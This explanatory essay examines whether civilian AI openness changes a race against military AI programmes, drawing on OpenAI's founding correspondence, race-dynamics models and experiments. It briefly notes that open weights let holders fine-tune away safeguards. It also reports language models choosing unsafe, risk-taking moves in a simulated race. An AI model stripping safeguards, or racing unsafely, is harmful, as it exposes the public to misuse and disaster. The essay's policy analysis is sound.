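# Whether open civilian AI development changes the outcome of a race with military programmes

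## The question, the actors and the kinds of openness

Openness in AI development means making AI work available to outsiders. The work may be a research paper, code, a finished model, a safety method, or just news of what a system can do. Companies, universities and non-profits that build AI mainly for civilian users are open to varying degrees. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also build and buy AI, and they can read whatever civilians publish without publishing anything themselves.

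A public dispute over openness broke out in December 2015, when a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, to share any patents, and to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that month in *Should AI Be Open?* Musk thought there would be either many AIs or a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could also use OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He worried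 about a single AI far stronger than everything else, with nothing to counteract it.

Their private letters were more about Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The letter is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

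The announcement mentions no government or army. States first appear in the founders' correspondence in July 2017, in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk had read about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and he suggested this might be another reason to change course. If the danger is that one actor ends up with AI that nobody can match, does it help to make AI available to everyone, including states that are building their own in secret?

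The founders had never meant the promise to be unconditional. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk Alexander's post, in which he objects that a careless developer can download a careful one's work and finish first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came nearer, and that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk answered only "Yup", a reply that OpenAI (2024) reproduced in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

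### What there is to release

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers choose a structure for the function and a procedure for training it (the algorithms), write code to carry out the procedure, and run the code on a large amount of data. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the outputs improve. The model's behaviour is stored in these weights and is learned rather than written by hand. Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity used in this process.

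A paper gives outsiders an idea and saves them some failed attempts, but they still have to make the idea work. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on the exact settings and hardware. Published code removes much of that difficulty, but outsiders still need data and compute.

Weights are worth more, since they are the product of the expensive training run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone who holds them can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, and can get around its built-in safeguards with minimal cost and effort. The holder usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight"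 to "open-source", which in software implies much more openness. Publishing weights is also irreversible, because people copy the files and the developer cannot recall them.

With a closed model, an outsider gets only the outputs, through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can screen the outsider's queries, whereas a downloaded model comes without that filter. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

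Any number of laboratories can use a published algorithm at once, but compute cannot be published, and a chip in use at one laboratory is unavailable to the rest. The value of a published idea to a rival therefore depends on whether ideas or chips are scarcer. OpenAI's founders changed their minds about this within about a year. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that nobody could build advanced AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that big clusters of machines mattered less. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train models, to 5,000, and estimated that Google's Brain team had around 100,000. When ideas are scarce, readers get nearly everything they lack from a publication, but when chips are scarce it mainly helps readers who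 can afford many of them, including governments.

### Kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first extended treatment of the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", rather than a yes-or-no matter. Google and Facebook at that time presented their latest work at conferences and released a good deal of code, but they were far from fully open. A laboratory could go further by installing webcams and microphones to let outsiders listen in on its research conversations and management meetings.

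Five kinds matter for a race with military programmes:

- Openness about science and code covers papers, algorithms and software. This is what Bostrom meant by the word when he did not specify.
- Openness of weights means publishing a trained model for anyone to download, run and modify. Weights are missing from Bostrom's list, though they are now the main object of dispute. OpenAI itself released open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019.
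- Openness about safety methods means sharing techniques for keeping AI under control, and what a developer has learned about the risks.
- Openness about capabilities means disclosing what one's systems can do now and what one expects of the next ones.
- Openness about goals covers what a developer wants AI for, what it plans, and who governs it.

Krakovna sorts what a developer might share into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the make-up of an ethics board), and argues that the developer can decide on each item separately. In her example, a developer could publish the code that defines what a system is trained to aim at but withhold the code that does the training, so that the public could inspect the aim without being able to build the system.

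The separation has limits, though, because a useful account of how to control a system may well have to describe how the system works. Bostrom recommends sharing safety techniques as long as this does not reveal too much else.

Openness can also vary over time. A laboratory may publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop when it comes near, which is roughly what Sutskever proposed. Bostrom noted that a policy of openness the laboratory can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI, so it gives up one of the main reasons for being open.

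### How states take part

A state can develop military AI in a secret laboratory with its own staff and compute. Such a laboratory draws on published science, as any university does. A state can also join the race in at least four other ways.

A state can contract with companies, either for systems built to order or for access to existing models. This is now policy in the United States, where a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 commits the government to using the most capable AI for national security. Ondrejka (2026) discusses and welcomes the memorandum in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*.

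A government can also take over a developer. OpenAI's founders considered this as early as 2017, when Musk raised the matter of China. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, answered with a three-step path for the organisation: a research non-profit, then a for-profit company with its own hardware, then "Government project (when: ??)". Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, since it would let a government see exactly when and where to step in. But openness about science and code might make it less likely, because the work would then be spread over many laboratories and countries, leaving less to seize in any one of them.

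Espionage is another route. The investor Marc Andreessen called OpenAI "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" (Hetzner 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). His remark was an outsider's taunt, not an audit finding. The concern is still serious, because a developer that keeps its work closed and guards it badly exposes it to the people it most wants to exclude.

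Last, a state can use what is public. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

A civilian developer's decision to publish or withhold matters much more on some of these routes than on others. It determines whether a military can download the weights. It makes hardly any difference to a government that holds a contract with the developer or has taken it over, since that government gets the unpublished work as well. Contracts and takeovers are mostly open to the developer's own government, while foreign programmes have to rely on their own laboratories, spies and the public record. Withholding, where it works at all, therefore mainly hinders foreign programmes.

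### Two meanings of leading

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems, whether released or not. A developer leads in capability when its systems are at the frontier and the next developer's are not. Its lead is the gap between its systems and the next developer's, which people measure in test scores or months. A follower is a developer behind the leader that can catch up through its own work or by using the leader's.

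The leader in adoption is whoever's models the most people and firms build on, and those need not be the best. American developers are ahead in capability. *Media Monitor* reports that in October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, with open models only a few months behind. Yet *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and warns that the United States could cede the global ecosystem to China. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) likewise says the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

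The same release can therefore win the race for adoption and weaken its maker's position in the race for capability. Free weights spread quickly, but competitors can also see from them how far the developer has got. A secret military programme, by contrast, could lead the world in capability with no outside users and no place in any public ranking. Claims that openness helps a country "lead" are often about adoption, while the fear of military AI is mostly about capability.

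### The two arguments

Today's quarrel is largely about weights. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a more cautious approach; each has a business that fits his view. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* also cites, names the prevention of a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. That was Musk's reason in 2015. Applied to a world with military programmes, the case for openness goes like this:

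1. Military programmes will exist whatever civilians do. Altman thought nobody could stop AI in general, and a civilian laboratory that stops publishing does not close a military one.
2. The worst outcome is a monopoly, and a secret programme might be the monopolist. If many actors have AI of about the same strength, they can keep any one bad actor in check.
3. Open work attracts talent. Researchers like employers who let them publish, because publication makes their reputation, and Bostrom judged the pull strongest on the most capable young ones.
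4. Open work also attracts scrutiny. Developers can fool themselves about the safety of a system more easily than about its abilities, which they can test more objectively, so outside critics do the most good on safety.
5. Civilian developers should therefore publish. Secrecy would cost them allies, recruits and critics, and the military programmes would carry on regardless.

The case against starts from the same first premise and draws the opposite conclusion:

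1. Military programmes will exist, and they can read everything that civilians publish while returning nothing.
2. A secret programme therefore has the public work plus its own, and civilians have only the public work. Publishing cannot keep a careful developer ahead, "careful" meaning willing to give up some speed or performance to lower the risk of disaster.
3. A lead is what pays for caution. A developer with a rival at its heels cannot stop to test a system, or accept a safer but weaker one, without losing first place.
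4. Careful civilian developers should therefore keep their most important work to themselves. By publishing it they spend the lead that would have let them be careful, and some of the benefit goes to programmes that may not be careful at all.

Many of these arguments are compatible. Someone can accept both that openness brings recruits and critics and that secret programmes read the results. The two sides disagree about whether a monopoly or a careless winner is more to be feared, and a secret military programme could turn out to be both. The case against openness also depends heavily on its third premise, that a lead makes a developer more cautious. If the leader would race on anyway, a developer that gives away its lead loses no safety by doing so.

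## Why the size of the lead affects safety

The case against openness depends on the claim that a lead makes a developer more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of this idea, in which a developer that would prefer to be safe still takes large risks when a rival is close behind. Later models of AI competition build on it, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists underinvestment in safety under competition as one of the field's familiar mechanisms.

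### The model step by step

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 0.3 chance of causing one.

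The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is large, teams differ widely in capability and gain little by skipping precautions. If µ is close to 0, almost any team can win by being reckless, so all of them drop their precautions.

The teams also care who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

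Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. (The model also covers teams that know less, which bears on whether developers should disclose what their systems can do.) Call the gap between the leader and the next team Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, and the follower's options determine how much that is:

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall just below s − Δ.
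2. If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. Success is worth 1, so overtaking is worth s − Δ.
3. If it concedes, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower. Conceding is worth s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is better only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
5. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e. With more safety it would lose the race, and with less it would run extra risk for nothing. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can afford complete safety.

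At e = 1, a follower has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so the leader can trade capability for safety only up to the size of its lead. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.3, the lead is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.4. If the follower's capability is 0.7 instead, the lead is 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8, even though the leader's ability and values are the same.

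The same lead allows a higher safety level when enmity is lower. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.6 is more than enough for complete safety.

These are risks for a given lead. Since chance sets the capabilities, the lead varies from race to race, and Armstrong and colleagues average over all the possibilities. As long as µ is no greater than e, the average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). For µ = 1, their formulas give:

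| Teams | Enmity | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

More teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the average gap between the best two, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. Enmity matters just as much in this range, since five teams at half enmity run about the same risk as two at full enmity. Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the model can indicate the direction of each effect, but its numbers are not forecasts.

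Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of firms using a different argument. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms shifts effort towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to leave it worse off.

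Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity and suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to do it. Sharing may lower enmity, e, but it also shrinks the leader's lead, Δ. The leader's safety, Δ/e, could therefore rise or fall, which complicates the argument that their model seems to support.

### What changes when the rival is military

The model fits a race between similar laboratories better than one between a company and an army. At least four of its simplifications matter here.

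Enmity is the same for everyone in the model, but a company and a foreign army may feel very differently about losing. Only the follower's enmity enters the derivation above, because only the follower is deciding whether to overtake. If a military follower regards defeat as a catastrophe, the civilian leader's safety is the same as if both were bitter enemies, even if the leader would be fairly content to see someone else succeed. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than let its rival win.

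The hostility of real followers is hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks losing would be very bad. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the United States, if it were in the lead, could overestimate its followers' hostility and sacrifice safety needlessly, or provoke the race it fears.

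The teams also have equal knowledge of each other, but a company racing a secret military programme does not know Δ, so it cannot adjust its safety to Δ. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that hold back as long as their rivals do, but that see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and so gain more by no longer holding back. The delay is presumably very long for a secret programme.

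Only the winner can cause a disaster in the Armstrong model. But a military programme that comes second may still field something dangerous, whatever precautions the leader takes. *Information Hazards in AI Races* allows for losers that affect safety, and finds that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. The reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the harm.

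Finally, the model does not represent time. Each team chooses once and then the race ends, so no team can wait, learn, catch up or respond.

This model also assumes that disaster is at most 1 worse than losing the race safely, and no worse at e = 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let disaster be worse than defeat by any amount. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. When the states are nearly level, they tend to race unless they regard catastrophe as extremely bad, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. When the gap is wide, the leader may find it rational to pause while the follower races on for the chance to overtake.

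### When the follower takes the risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies that kind of follower more closely. It models two states racing to be the first to use a risky technology for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and has some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, field the most powerful version it knows how to build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of finishing first, but at a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can use it without risking a disaster.

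This model fills two of the gaps in the earlier one, since the race unfolds over time and either side can cause the disaster. It does not fill the other two. It assumes that both states have the same level of enmity, that each can see how much the other knows, and that losing is always better than disaster.

Greater knowledge lets a state get the same performance from a technology at lower risk. In one numerical illustration, a state that fields the best version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, while a state that fields a version one level below its best has a 1 per cent chance. A follower at the bottom level therefore runs an 11 per cent risk with its crude technology. If it moves up a level, it can get the same performance at a 1 per cent risk.

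Whether the follower gambles depends on enmity and on how well its crude technology works. Stafford and colleagues multiply the two together, and the result falls into three ranges:

- If the product is very small, neither state uses the technology until it has mastered it, and there is no risk.
- If it is moderate, the follower waits. The leader fields a weaker version or nothing. Should the follower catch up, both field the weaker version, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.
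- If it is large, the follower gambles at once with the best it has. The leader fields something too, sometimes its own riskiest version, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Here the race becomes safer if the follower catches up.

Their analogy is with runners near the finish. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. Runners a little way back are the most likely to cheat, because they are close enough to win, but only by cutting a corner. So a lead can be safe if it is big enough to make the follower give up, but a smaller lead can be dangerous because the follower may cut corners on safety to catch up.

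They prove the pattern only when the weaker version is quite safe, the powerful one is moderately risky, and progress is either slow or fast. Their calculations suggest that it holds more widely, including in races with more than two states and in races where no level of knowledge is completely safe. When there are several equilibria (sets of choices that neither side would change on its own), they look at the least dangerous one, so the risks they find are best cases. In their model, a state's chance of finishing does not depend on how far ahead its rival is, which favours the follower. If a leader could pull so far ahead that nobody could win from behind, the frustrated follower would matter less.

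The two models contradict each other because they make different assumptions about what a follower gains by catching up. In the Armstrong model it only becomes a closer threat, while in the race between states it also learns to get the same performance more safely. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes systems powerful also makes them easier to control. Some of it probably does, since a developer that understands its system well can often improve it and foresee its failures. But a follower that steals or downloads an AI model can become more capable without learning much about why that model behaves as it does, and in that case the Armstrong model fits better.

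Stafford and colleagues also vary how sharply safety trades off against performance, and find that a safer technology can make the race more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.3, neither state fields its most powerful version short of mastery if the risk per attempt is above about 20 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, they field it only when they are level. Below 17 per cent, they field it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total chance of disaster, because both states would start fielding versions they had previously held back. This is known as risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one is less dangerous. Once both states are fielding their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger, and they reach that point sooner when enmity is high.

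Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues also found this, and it is the most consistent result across the models.

Stafford and colleagues write in their draft that if openness brings two hostile states to the same level of knowledge, they should take less risk than if one were behind. But openness can also mean that a follower that had no hope of winning might now win by gambling, which could raise the risk dramatically. They add that a leader with a temporary advantage has reason to exploit it quickly, before the others catch up.

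### Testing the theory on people

All of this assumes that racers calculate correctly and act on the result. Two experiments from 2026 studied how players behave in a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the original model, developers repeatedly choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster and cheaper but may bring a setback. Over time, they copy the most successful strategies. When the final prize is near and large, developers who ignore safety tend to prevail unless setbacks are very likely. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, everyone is better off working safely when the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent, but developers come to prefer safety on their own only when it is above 78 per cent. Between those figures, they come to work unsafely, which leaves them all worse off.

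In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han released *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study that put people into such a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. After dropouts and exclusions, they analysed 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

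Winners who had played Unsafe could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over a race of average length, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

Participants still chose Unsafe often, 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. They had also predicted that people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

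The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers devised after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe as if the rival had also chosen Safe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). Position mattered less. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (−0.296, p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks.

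This evidence only weakly supports the title. The effect of position is just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The effect also reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe, who played Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned, neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) is significant.

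More seriously, the design cannot isolate the effect of a lead. Both players started level, and a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival. Players who were behind had therefore been more careful up to that point and had faced a less careful opponent. Either fact could explain what they did next. Fixing this would require assigning head starts at random.

### Language models in the same race

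In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (August 2026) had language models play the game and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-authored this study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

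The models reacted differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, as the theory of the desperate follower would suggest. GPT-5.4-nano chose it at nearly the same rate in both positions, 84 per cent when leading and 87 per cent when last. When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano a risk-loving character, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is an artefact, because frequent Unsafe play puts a player in the lead.

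The models' instructions affected their play far more than their position in the race did. Changing the character in the prompt from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for human players here, let alone for governments. If AI systems played rival states in a simulated crisis, the outcome could depend mostly on how the prompts were worded.

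### From players to states

The laboratory experiment with human players gives some reason to think that, as the models predict, one racer's recklessness spreads to the other, even when each bears the risk alone and mutual restraint would leave both better off. A civilian developer might therefore become less careful if it learns, or only suspects, that a military rival has dropped its precautions.

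The game cannot show how strong the effect would be between states. The players were strangers competing for £2 over about nine rounds, with no way to negotiate, inspect each other or appeal to a regulator. They could see each other's moves and exact positions, whereas a secret programme hides both. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, while the disasters that worry race theorists would hurt everyone. A state's decision also passes through ministries, generals and scientists who may disagree about the risk. These differences would not all change the effect in the same direction, and larger stakes alone might make governments either more cautious or more desperate than the players.

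Few historical cases involve a known chance of shared disaster, but Stafford and colleagues open with one. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead, yet the programme did not pause when Germany surrendered two months before the test. The lead was not the only influence on that decision, since the war with Japan was still going on and the physicists by then thought the danger very small. The case still counts somewhat against the view that a lead makes a developer careful, because the United States carried on after losing the rival it feared most.

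## What happens to the gap when the leader publishes

A leader that publishes its research gives away ideas and code but keeps its chips, its data and its staff. How much of its lead it loses depends on how much of that lead came from the ideas. Bostrom argued in 2017 that publication would make the race closer and that this could be dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers differ in what they can build because they have different algorithms, code, data and compute.
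2. Publishing science and code removes the differences in algorithms and code. Developers then differ mainly in data and compute.
3. More developers can therefore build systems close to the best ones, and the leader is less far ahead of them.
4. With rivals so close, the leader cannot stop to work on safety, or accept a safety measure that weakens its system, without giving up first place.
5. The more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to hold back.

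In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides from January 2017, Bostrom guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers share little, a few months ahead if they share a lot, and not ahead at all if they are completely open. A gap of zero is hard to reconcile with the second step of his argument, because some developers would still have more chips than others.

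Publication also takes time to narrow the gap. The developer that had an idea may be the only one able to use it until others get it working themselves. Firms do original research partly to maintain their ability to understand other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. A secret programme with few capable researchers would therefore get less out of the public literature than its access suggests.

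### What the leader gives up and what it gains

A leader can use its lead to pause. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test, work that developers can start only once the rest of the system works. A leader two years ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one only three months ahead has to give up either the control method or its lead.

It can also use the lead to run a weaker system. In another of his examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a long lead can accept that, at least until it finds a better method or gets the other developers to agree not to launch the faster kind. In the Armstrong model, where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, both examples amount to a smaller lead.

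These losses have to be weighed against the benefit that OpenAI's founders had in mind, a lower chance that a small group takes all the gains and power. Bostrom agreed that openness has this effect, but he thought its value depends on who would otherwise have controlled the future and what they would have done with it.

He was more sceptical of the founders' other hope, that many AIs would keep each other in check. Openness makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems might all share the same flaw. A balance among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. He noted that competition among modern humans in prehistory did little to protect other human species. He also worried that some future technology might make attack far easier than defence. Any small group that had it could then do enormous damage, and the risk would grow with the number of groups.

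The other benefit is outside work on safety. Openness lets outsiders make a system more powerful as well as safer, but Bostrom gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety. And since everyone benefits from safety, whoever produces it, researchers with no stake in the company are relatively more likely than its staff to work on it. The second reason is reversed for an unusually public-spirited developer, because newcomers would dilute its concern for safety. He added that most groups will think they are exceptionally public-spirited, whether or not they are.

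He tentatively concluded that losing the ability to pause or to accept a weaker system is an important drawback for anyone mainly concerned with avoiding human extinction or a comparable disaster. He thought the political effects probably counted against openness too. Someone who cares most about people alive today has more reason to welcome a close race, because it makes those people more likely to get some share of the benefits.

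### The key-ideas model

Openness also changes who is likely to win. Bostrom illustrated this in an endnote with a small model that he called too simple to be realistic.

Suppose building advanced AI takes k key ideas that nobody has yet, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a researcher working alone has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry). A group of n researchers who share everything has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The lone researcher has all k ideas with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

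With r = 0.1, one year of work and a group of ten, p is 0.095 and q is 0.632. The chances of success are then:

| Ideas missing | One researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 times |

The group has ten times the staff, but when three ideas are missing, it is far more than ten times as likely to find them all, because it needs luck with each idea and is more than six times as likely to have it each time.

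These are the chances of finishing within a year, and the odds of finishing first have to be worked out separately. Suppose the group and the lone researcher both work until one of them has all the missing ideas. If three ideas are missing and both keep their discoveries secret, the same assumptions make the group about 110 times as likely to win. If both publish each idea as they find it, whoever finds the last one wins, and the group is only ten times as likely to be the winner. That ratio equals its advantage in staff, however many ideas were missing at the start.

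Large organisations have an advantage when everyone keeps secrets, and the largest could be national projects. Openness gives a small group a chance of winning the race roughly in proportion to its size. OpenAI in 2015 was a small laboratory worried about Google, so openness suited its position as well as its principles. A government with the world's largest research staff therefore has a reason to prefer that everyone keep secrets.

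Secrecy also slows everyone down. If ten researchers work separately and in secret, the chance that any one of them has all three ideas within a year is under 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the ten as a team. The delay hurts those who want AI soon and helps those who want more time to prepare.

The group's advantage depends heavily on the time allowed. With three ideas missing, it falls from about 290 times over one year to about 4 times over ten, because by then even a lone researcher has a fair chance of finding all three. The model also leaves out computing hardware, so a researcher who gets the last idea wins at once, even with nothing to run it on.

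Bostrom thought this omission could reverse the conclusion. If everyone has the ideas and hardware is scarce, whoever has the most chips will win. Chips cost money and governments can control them to some extent, so they tend to go to those who are already rich and powerful, whereas a breakthrough can happen anywhere. Openness would strengthen existing powers if chips are scarce and weaken them if ideas are. Bostrom did not know in 2017 which it would be, so publishing could either help or backfire for a small civilian laboratory that hopes to keep armies from dominating AI.

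### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander made the case against openness with two characters. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins, because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would see the danger, join Dr. Good and put him far ahead.

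Publishing destroys the leader's advantage. Dr. Good works out the principles and puts his results online, but holds off building the final system until he has finished testing. Dr. Amoral downloads the results, runs them on his supercomputer and skips the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

Alexander accepted that openness could prevent one owner of AI from gaining too much power if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. But he thought the benefit would be small even then, because a government would have time to break up or regulate a company that grew too strong. If AI could become stronger than the American armed forces before anyone reacted, he thought giving the research to everybody would be reckless. He also pointed out that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its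 advantage.

This reply is weaker when the feared monopolist is a state. Alexander relies on government to restrain a company, but nobody can restrain a government with a secret programme in the same way. The monopoly on nuclear weapons was one such case, and it lasted only a few years.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk this post in January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record. Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. He had a stake in the question, since OpenAI's founders had set out to compete with his employer. Sutskever, who answered the post for Musk, thought the danger was an unscrupulous person with "access to overwhelming amount of hardware".

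Alexander gave up part of his argument in August 2026, in a note to *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he and other early critics had not known about compute, training or scaling, and had pictured AI as "algorithms that could simply leak". Anyone who obtained such an AI could have become a frontier laboratory, whereas people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve it. He is now neutral about open weights, though he doubts that they can last.

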